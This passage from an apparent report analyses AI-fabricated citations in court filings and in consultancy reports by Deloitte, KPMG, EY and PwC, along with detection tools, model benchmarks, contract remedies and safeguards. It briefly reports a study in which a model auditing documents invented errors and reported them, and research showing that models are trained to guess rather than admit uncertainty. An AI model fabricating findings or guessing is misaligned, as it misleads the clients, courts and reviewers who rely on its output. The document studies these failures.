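Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI hallucinations. It contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, so the database leaves out false citations that nobody noticed or that a judge ignored.

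The number of cases seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and does not consider hallucinations a major problem in the courts.

Part of the fall may disappear as Charlotin adds more decisions to the database. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years if Robert's figures go by the date of the decision. In that case, Charlotin must have added more than 200 older cases since the end of December 2025, when the database held about 712 cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). He will probably add more from the latest quarters too. The recent drop is harder to explain by late additions, because at the pace of its first 54 days, the fourth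 quarter would end with about 200 cases, little more than half the third quarter's total.

For court filings, at least, the error rate can be roughly estimated. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, a page by a company that sells software to law firms, compares about 955 American cases in Charlotin's database with roughly 40 million cases filed in the United States since January 2023, or about one in 41,000. This ratio understates the problem because it includes many cases in which nobody filed a legal argument and counts only the errors that somebody caught.

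Lawyers are the best comparison for consultants because both sell expert work, but lawyers account for a minority of the cases. Most involve people representing themselves, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). The barrister Matthew Lee separately lists 100 confirmed or suspected British cases in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026). He provisionally attributes 64% to people without a lawyer and 18% to lawyers or their firms, with the rest mixed or unclear. Lee warns that these shares don't show which group makes errors more often. That would require knowing how many filings each group made.

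A false citation in court is also more likely to be discovered than one in a consulting report. Opposing lawyers gain by finding it, and a judge may look up the case. Nobody had a similar reason to check a free report on loyalty points until GPTZero began doing so.

The errors that remain may be harder to find. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, an American appeals court, observed that the problem now often involves false quotations and false statements about the law, according to *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026). A lawyer can confirm that a case exists and still miss these errors, so a falling count of invented cases might overstate the improvement.

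### Why checkers miss false references

Editors, peer reviewers and authors miss most false references. Zhao and colleagues tracked 2,241 biology preprints on bioRxiv that had unmatched references and estimated that 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there in the published versions. They also estimated that 78.8% of non-existent references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, though auditing reference lists is not the moderators' job.

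Spot checks work badly when only one or two references are false. Suppose that a partner opens five of a report's 40 references, two of which are invented. The chance of missing both is

(35 × 34) ÷ (40 × 39) ≈ 76%

The partner would usually conclude that the references were fine, and after several such reports, checking would start to feel like a waste of time.

People also judge AI output less well than they judge their own work. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues recruited 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group and gave about half of them a business problem designed to mislead GPT-4, the leading model at the time. To solve it, a consultant had to notice that interviews with a company's staff changed the meaning of its sales figures. About 84% of the consultants who worked without AI got the right answer, compared with 70% of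 those given GPT-4 alone and 60% of those also given a short training in how to use it.

That experiment is old, and current models might solve the problem easily. It also tested consultants' judgment rather than their checking of references. But it shows that skilled consultants can accept a fluent wrong answer to a question they could have answered unaided, and that brief training does not necessarily help. A closer test would be to give consultants a draft containing planted false references, set an ordinary deadline, and count how many of the false references they find.

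Firms could use software to check references, but this would still leave a lot of work for people. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tried five free tools on 104 references, including 33 they had confirmed by hand to be faulty. The most sensitive, RefChecker, caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound references, so a person would still have to check 68 of the 104. HalluCiteChecker flagged only 20 sound references but missed 15 faulty ones. The tools would probably do worse on consultants' shortened references.

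A language model asked to review a whole report can invent errors. *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026) planted absurd statements in real academic documents and asked a model to find them. When given more documents than it could process, the model made up plausible absurdities and reported those instead. A reviewer who trusted its list would waste time looking for errors that weren't there and could miss the real ones.

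### Pressure to use AI inside the firms

Consultants now use AI for the tasks in which false references arise. In a Management Consultancies Association survey published at the start of 2026 and reported by Raconteur, 76% of member firms used AI for research and gathering information, and about two-thirds used it for producing text and automating work. Many of these firms are smaller than the Big Four. The survey also counts firms rather than reports, so a firm where one team uses ChatGPT for research counts the same as one where everybody does.

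The Big Four have also spent heavily on AI. According to Raconteur, EY put US$1.4 billion into its AI platform and KPMG announced a US$2 billion investment, both in 2023, while Deloitte has committed US$3 billion by 2030. In May 2026, days after GPTZero exposed EY's report, Anthropic announced that KPMG would build Claude models into its main software. In 2025 the four firms advertised more jobs for AI specialists than for traditional auditors.

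A firm that has spent billions on AI wants its staff to use it, but these figures do not show how hard managers push. Stronger evidence would be a target for AI use, a question about it in appraisals, or fewer hours allowed for a report. The clearest example among the cases here is Accenture, a firm outside the Big Four that reportedly considers AI use when deciding promotions. If a firm rewards consultants for using AI but not for finding its mistakes, they have little reason to spend the time they save on checking its output.

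Academic data offer some indirect support for the idea that false references are more common when authors produce more. Zhao and colleagues found that SSRN authors who cited hallucinated works had published 73% fewer papers before 2023 than comparable authors, but had largely caught up by 2025. Papers by one person or a small team also had more false references than papers by large teams. A marketing report by a few busy people is more like those papers than like a large clinical trial. But these are correlations, and inexperienced authors may instead have missed false titles because they knew too little of the literature.

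### Whether better models solve the problem

Models have improved, but without a search tool they still invent many references. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on 69 passages from biomedical papers, each with one reference removed. The models had to supply the missing reference from memory. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that did not exist. The rate was 35.3% for the five models released in 2026.

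Those rates are probably higher than a consultant would see. In 50 of the 69 passages, the missing reference had itself been fabricated, so no real paper may have fitted the passage. The prompt also required full details, including an identifier. The newest model tested dates from May 2026, and developers have since released stronger ones.

The results are more useful for showing what kind of error remains. When a model's citation had a real paper's title and a working identifier, the journal was correct 97.1% of the time but the author list only 51.7%. In the incorrect lists, the first author was typically right and the others were made up. Someone who searched for the title would find the paper and might not notice the false names.

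*Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) tested three leading models on who had written papers from a set of 9,108 across eight disciplines. The models invented authors more often for papers with fewer citations. In a multiple-choice version, they could often recognise authors they had failed to recall. The weakness on rarely cited work is a problem for consultants, who tend to cite local studies, company announcements and government documents that few other people cite.

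A model could avoid many of these errors by declining to answer when it lacks the information. In the test by Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52.1% of the time, and only 10.2% of its responses were fabricated, the lowest rate of any model tested. But when it answered, 21.3% of its references were fabricated.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this tendency to guess in newer models. The firm's AA-Omniscience test asks factual questions, and its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model guesses at, out of those it cannot answer correctly. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini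 4 Argon.

A rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of answers are wrong. The share of all questions that a model answers wrongly is

(1 − share it answers correctly) × hallucination rate

Suppose one model answers 80% of questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 59%. It gives a wrong answer to 0.2 × 0.59, or about 12%, of all questions. A model that answers 60% correctly but has a hallucination rate of 11% gives a wrong answer to about 4%. The second model would be safer for a consultant looking for sources, even though it answers fewer questions correctly.

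The gap between 59% and 4% suggests that guessing is partly a choice by developers. Santosh Vempala, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told Raconteur that training rewards models for guessing over expressing uncertainty. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer costs k points and "I don't know" earns nothing, guessing pays whenever the chance of being right is above

k ÷ (1 + k)

If there is no penalty for wrong answers, a model should always guess. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, the model should guess only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. Developers could therefore reduce guessing by changing how they score answers.

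Both tests measure recall, the ability to answer without looking anything up, but many consultants use tools that search the web. A recall test cannot detect the errors that arise when such a tool misreads a real page. The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report* suggests that careless use of AI search may have been the root cause at KPMG. A model with a hallucination rate of 4%, or even one that never guessed from memory, could produce a report with the same mistakes.

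Lawyers have had research tools with built-in search for several years, but these have not been reliable. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such tools. Today's versions may well be more accurate. Zhao and colleagues think the spread of AI search may even help explain why false references rose sharply in mid-2024, a year and a half after ChatGPT's release, because the new tools made it easy to generate citations automatically.

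More generally, the number of errors that readers see depends on people as well as on models:

published errors = references written with AI × share that are false × share that checkers miss

If a better model halves the share of false references while firms triple their use of AI, published errors rise by half. If reviewers also trust the better model more, and miss 80% of the errors instead of 60%, published errors double instead. The fall in court cases suggests that models can improve faster than their use grows, at least where opponents and judges check the references. The rate in academic papers was still rising in early 2026, but those papers took months to appear, so they partly reflect older models.

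For consulting, a more useful test than recall would be to ask a model with web search for something a marketing team would request, such as 40 examples of companies using AI agents. People would then open every source and count how many supported the claims they were cited for.

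## Refunds, corrections and rules on AI use

Some bad reports will get through whichever model consultants use. What happens next depends mostly on whether anyone paid for the report.

### What a paying client can claim

Deloitte did its review for the Australian federal government under a standard agreement for approved consultants. The Department of Finance's *Panel Head Agreement* (2023) requires consultants to work with "due skill and care" and correct their own errors. Deloitte's copy may differ in places, but the clause numbers in its September 2025 letter match the 2023 version. The government could therefore insist on a correction, but to get money back it needed either Deloitte's consent or a good argument that the firm had broken the contract.

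The employment department had such an argument for the last instalment, which depended on the report's quality, and it got that money back. Its position would have been stronger if it had not yet paid. The Department of Finance's *Management Advisory Services Panel for the Whole of Australia Government* (2026), a guide for officials who hire consultants, recommends tying payments to milestones for this kind of reason.

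But federal departments must also pay suppliers quickly. The current order form for consultants, the Department of Finance's *Schedule 6* (2025), gives departments at most 20 days to pay. Deloitte delivered its final report on 4 July 2025, and Christopher Rudge did not read it until early August. Under those terms, an invoice sent on delivery would have been due before then. Withholding the final payment helps only if someone has to look up the sources before it is made.

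Publicity also helps clients get refunds. Western Australia pressed for its refund after Guardian Australia found the wrong totals. But publicity does not guarantee a refund, and Deloitte is not known to have repaid anything in Newfoundland and Labrador or in Wellington, where council officials documented the errors themselves.

In Newfoundland and Labrador, the client may not have wanted to call the work defective. The health department told the journalist Brake that the plan's long-term value lay in its model for forecasting staff numbers, which the false citations did not affect (*Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report*, 2026). Brake also describes government emails about a press statement of 20 November 2025. According to a note on the draft, the health minister, the deputy minister and "Deloitte" had approved it. Deloitte then asked for a small edit, but the minister, Lela Evans,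 was not comfortable with the result and wrote a different statement.

The department says it consulted Deloitte only to confirm the timeline of the firm's review. Officials blacked out the draft before releasing the emails, so outsiders can't check this. Still, asking a supplier to approve a statement about its own mistakes weakens a government's position when demanding a refund.

### What readers of a free report can expect

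Readers have no contract to enforce. A reader who lost money by relying on a false figure could try to sue, but would have to overcome disclaimers like EY's. Nobody is known to have tried.

Organisations that a report misdescribes seem to have more influence. KPMG withdrew its report after UBS and three other organisations contradicted it. No government is known to have contradicted PwC over Citizen Pulse, and PwC chose to update its citations instead. However, EY withdrew its study without any such complaint, so it is largely up to the firm whether to withdraw a report or correct it.

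Corrections can also go unnoticed, and clients can do as little to publicize them as the firms. According to RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025), the department posted the corrected Australian report on its website on a Friday, just before a long weekend in much of the country.

### Why audit has a regulator and consulting does not

When a firm audits a listed company, a partner from outside the audit team reviews the main judgments before the firm signs the audit report. Regulators inspect auditors' files and can fine a firm or ban a partner even if no investor has lost money. In 2024 the American audit regulator, the PCAOB, fined KPMG's Dutch firm US$25 million over cheating in internal training tests and false statements to investigators, although the case did not concern a faulty audit.

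Nobody inspects consulting reports this way. Ryan Stack, who teaches accounting at Acadia University in Nova Scotia, told Brake that governments regulate audits because the public needs confidence in company accounts. He said the big firms expanded into consulting partly because it can be very profitable and gets less scrutiny, and that their consultants benefit from the auditors' reputation.

An accountant who works as a consultant must still follow the profession's code of ethics, which requires honesty and care in any professional work. But a firm can staff a consulting project without any accountants.

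### The complaint about Deloitte's health plan

In November 2025 Chris Bruce, a resident of Newfoundland's Codroy Valley, complained about Deloitte's health plan to CPA NL, the province's professional body for accountants. He objected to the apparent use of AI and alleged that Deloitte had acted in bad faith. In his view, the firm was trying "to sell a particular path" rather than looking for the best answer to the shortage of health workers.

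In March 2026 The Independent reported that CPA NL, which regulates accountants and their firms, had decided to investigate. Its complaints committee can caution a firm, suspend or restrict its licence, or send the case to a disciplinary panel.

The committee then found that it had no jurisdiction to consider the merits of the complaint. Its chair, Trevor McCormick, explained why to Bruce in a letter dated 28 May 2026, which Brake reported on 26 August. The province had hired Deloitte Inc., which is not registered with CPA NL. Deloitte LLP is registered, but McCormick wrote that it had no involvement in the report. The job was management consulting, and no member or student of CPA NL had worked on it.

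This did not clear Deloitte of wrongdoing. McCormick's reasoning seems sound, since a body that licenses accountants can't discipline non-accountants. But if a single CPA NL member had helped write the plan, the committee would have had someone to investigate. Oddly, then, a firm that keeps accountants off a report faces less oversight than one that includes them.

Bruce objects that the plan carries the plain Deloitte name and that only a mark on the last page shows which company wrote it, which he calls "reputational laundering". His complaint about the name is fair, but he goes too far when he says that accountants "certainly" would not have been allowed to use false citations, because a professional code punishes carelessness without preventing it. A government that thinks it is buying the accountants' standards could use the contract to require a registered firm or a named accountant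 to take responsibility for the report.

### The government as regulator

Where no regulator has authority, the buyer is the nearest substitute. Australia's federal government is a powerful buyer because, with limited exceptions, its departments must hire management consultants from a panel that the Department of Finance runs. A firm suspended from it loses access to most new federal consulting work.

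The department used this power in August 2024, when it suspended McNair yellowSquares, a research company. It readmitted the company a year later. By then, according to the Department of Finance's *Integrity in Procurement* (2026), the company had commissioned an independent investigation and tightened its checks on data, and its managing director had resigned.

Deloitte has so far been treated more leniently. The Department of Finance wrote to every federal agency that had hired the firm in the past year to ask about the firm's work, Media Dragon reports. In December 2025 the department was reviewing Deloitte's place on the list of approved suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025). The department is not known to have published the outcome of either inquiry.

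The department could also have treated the errors as a "Significant Event". Suppliers must report such events, which include serious matters that may harm the government's reputation, and the department can then give a supplier ten working days to draft a plan for preventing a repeat. Deloitte said in its September letter that the errors did not meet this test. That position was hard to defend when the press was already reporting that a government review had cited invented books. The department could have declared a Significant Event despite Deloitte's view, but whether it did so is not public.

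The government's regular reports on consultants would not reveal a problem like this one, because they cover only contracts worth A$2 million or more, far above the fee for Deloitte's review. The three reports that the finance minister had tabled by February 2026 listed no breaches of the supplier code of conduct. The latest also lists a seven-year, A$9.1 million contract for Deloitte to advise the Department of Finance on property, so the department was investigating one of its own advisers. That doesn't show that the department was lenient, but it is a good reason to publish what it found.

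Federal departments paused new contracts with KPMG Australia from 16 June 2026 while the Department of Finance reviewed the firm, the International Accounting Bulletin reported. KPMG called the pause "voluntary", according to Michael West Media's *Federal government warns consultancies on standards*. The pause began four days after GPTZero exposed KPMG International's report on AI, but there is no evidence that the two are connected.

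### Which rules came before the scandals

Several of the rules that governments now rely on are older than Deloitte's refund of October 2025. The table lists the main changes.

| Date | Government | Change | Specific to AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Australia | Suppliers must report Significant Events | No |
| 1 July 2024 | Australia | Code of conduct for suppliers | No |
| By 1 July 2025 | Australia | Optional contract clauses on AI | Yes |
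| 12 November 2025 | Australia | Plan to make consultants disclose AI use | Yes |
| 17 November 2025 | Australia | Officials must consider a supplier's ethical conduct | No |
| December 2025 | Australia | Order form for consultants with new AI clauses | Yes |
| By August 2026 | Newfoundland and Labrador | New policy on disclosing AI in procurement | Yes |

When Deloitte delivered its final report, Australian government agencies already had model clauses on AI that they could add to their contracts. The lawyers Dawson, Clarke and colleagues (2025) had described them three days earlier in *New model clauses for AI and what they mean for procurement*. Some of the clauses were for sellers who use AI in their work, such as consultants preparing reports, as the government's own lawyers explained in AGS's *Legal update no327*. But the clauses were optional, and they came too late for Deloitte's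 contract, signed in December 2024.

The Australian Government's *AI Plan for the Australian Public Service* (2025), released five weeks after the refund became public, would require consultants on the federal panel to disclose any planned use of AI when they quoted for work. They would also remain fully responsible for their work "regardless of whether generative AI is used", as the Oberon Review's *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors* reported. The Australian Government's *Appendix A* set deadlines of the end of 2025 for the panel and early 2026 for wider contract clauses. The plan covers far more than consultants, so the Deloitte case was probably not its main cause, though it may have sped up the rules for consultants.

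The December order form lets officials ban or allow AI on the job. If they allow it, the consultant must name each tool, explain what it is used for and how much, check the output for accuracy, and keep records that the agency can ask to see.

These conditions would have helped the employment department in 2025. Under the new clause, Deloitte would have breached its contract if it had used AI on the citations when the department had approved it only for analysing code, or if it had failed to check the AI's output. The department could also have demanded Deloitte's records instead of relying on the firm's changing explanations. The conditions would not have removed a nonexistent book from the footnotes, but they would have made a larger refund easier to justify.

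Agencies do not have to use the form. If a consultant uses a banned tool such as DeepSeek, the agency can end the contract at once, but the AI clause gives no such right if the consultant fails to check AI output. The option to ban AI may be impractical because the definition covers any system that infers from its input how to produce content or recommendations, which, read literally, could include a modern search engine. The Department of Finance also warns officials that excluding AI could make a project slower and more expensive.

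Brake reports that the health plan scandal prompted the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador to change its policy on disclosing AI use in procurement, but does not give the new wording or the date of the change. New Zealand is not known to have changed its rules after the Wellington dispute.

Accounting bodies and audit regulators have mostly issued guidance. Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, published guidance on AI in June 2025, before any of these scandals, but it concerns audits. In 2026, ICAEW published advice to its members on using AI. Ghani also points to a recent publication in which COSO, an American body known for its framework on internal controls, says that generative AI needs extra controls. Consultants who are not accountants don't have to follow any of this guidance unless their employer or client adopts it.

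### What the four firms changed

Deloitte Australia is the only one of the firms known to have disciplined anyone. Natalie James, the head of the employment department, told senators in December 2025 that she believed the firm had punished staff for not vetting AI output, but did not know how many. A source told the Australian Financial Review that the partner responsible was "retiring" from the firm. The Greens senator Barbara Pocock said that removing "one bad apple" would not change the firm's culture.

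None of the four firms is publicly known to have announced a new training programme or an extra review step in response to the errors. EY and KPMG are not known to have released the findings of their internal reviews, and PwC Middle East referred only to its existing quality controls.

The firms imply that they don't need new rules because the existing ones would have worked if staff had followed them. Deloitte has the strongest case, because it had already trained its staff to check AI output. If people ignored a good rule, a second one may not help, and having to complete more forms may leave staff less time to read the sources.

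Deloitte's two accounts of its review make this harder to accept, because under either one the firm needed to change something. The firm first said that staff reviewed the output and missed some errors, which would mean the rules were not good enough. Its chief executive later said that staff did not follow the rules, which would mean the firm had no reliable way to notice this before the report went to a client. A firm could support the argument by having people outside the project team audit a sample of finished reports and publishing the share in which somebody had opened every source.

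### Which safeguards would have worked

Critics and governments have proposed several safeguards. The fairest way to judge each one is by which of the known errors it would have stopped and what it would have cost. The table includes recalculating the figures, a safeguard Ghani recommends that is unrelated to references.

| Safeguard | Errors it would probably have stopped | Errors it would have missed | Main cost |
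|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosing AI use | None by itself | Faulty references in Western Australia, where Deloitte disclosed its use | A few lines in the quote |
| Source log | Crawford's invented books; KPMG's claim about UBS; PwC's claims about Citizen Pulse | Double counting in Wellington | Staff time for every reference |
| Automatic citation check | Crawford's invented books; PwC's missing Riyadh study | UBS; Citizen Pulse | Time spent on false alarms |
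| Named sign-off | None unless the person checks | EY's errors, despite three credited employees | Small, unless the person does the checks |
| Fee clawback | None directly | All errors in free reports | Higher fees and more disputes |
| Recalculating figures | Wrong totals in Western Australia; EY's two meanings of US$200 billion | Crawford's invented books | A few hours per report |

In a source log, a consultant would record who opened each source and copy out the passage that supports the claim. This would have stopped the most serious referencing errors, because nobody can copy a passage from a book that does not exist. It would also have exposed errors that a citation checker misses because the cited source exists, such as KPMG's claim about UBS. Australia's new order form requires consultants to keep records of the AI tools they used, but not of the sources they read.

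Logging citations would add a modest cost to a client report. Deloitte's Australian report had 141 citations. At ten minutes each, logging them would take 23.5 hours. At an assumed rate of A$300 an hour, that would cost A$7,050, or 1.6% of the fee. Deloitte's refund was nearly 14 times that amount. A consultant could still fake a log, but only by deliberately inventing a passage, which is much worse than forgetting to check.

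Automatic checks take less work and are worth running first, if somebody follows up the flags. They can't replace the log, because some problems would get past them. PwC's web addresses for Citizen Pulse all worked, so a check for broken links would not have flagged them.

Ghani also recommends that firms restrict staff to approved AI tools. This proposal looks weaker against these cases, because Deloitte staff used the firm's own approved system, MyAssist, on the faulty citations. His proposal to label AI-generated material is more promising. If Deloitte's reviewers had seen a label on every citation that software had completed, they would have known which ones to check.

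A named sign-off works only if the person has to confirm something specific. EY's report credited three employees by name, so readers knew whom to blame but couldn't tell whether any of them had opened the sources.

Fee clawback, a contract term that lets the client recover money for defective work, would make checking more worthwhile. By the rule given earlier, checking pays once the chance of exposure exceeds C ÷ L, the cost of checking divided by the loss. If the only loss is the refund that Deloitte actually paid, that threshold is

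7,050 ÷ 97,587 ≈ 7.2%

If the contract had put the whole fee at risk, it would have been

7,050 ÷ 440,000 ≈ 1.6%

A full clawback would therefore give a firm a reason to check even if it thought it was very unlikely to be caught. But it would be a harsh penalty for a wrong page number, and firms would raise their fees to cover the risk. A fairer term would base the repayment on how many of the report's claims had no support.
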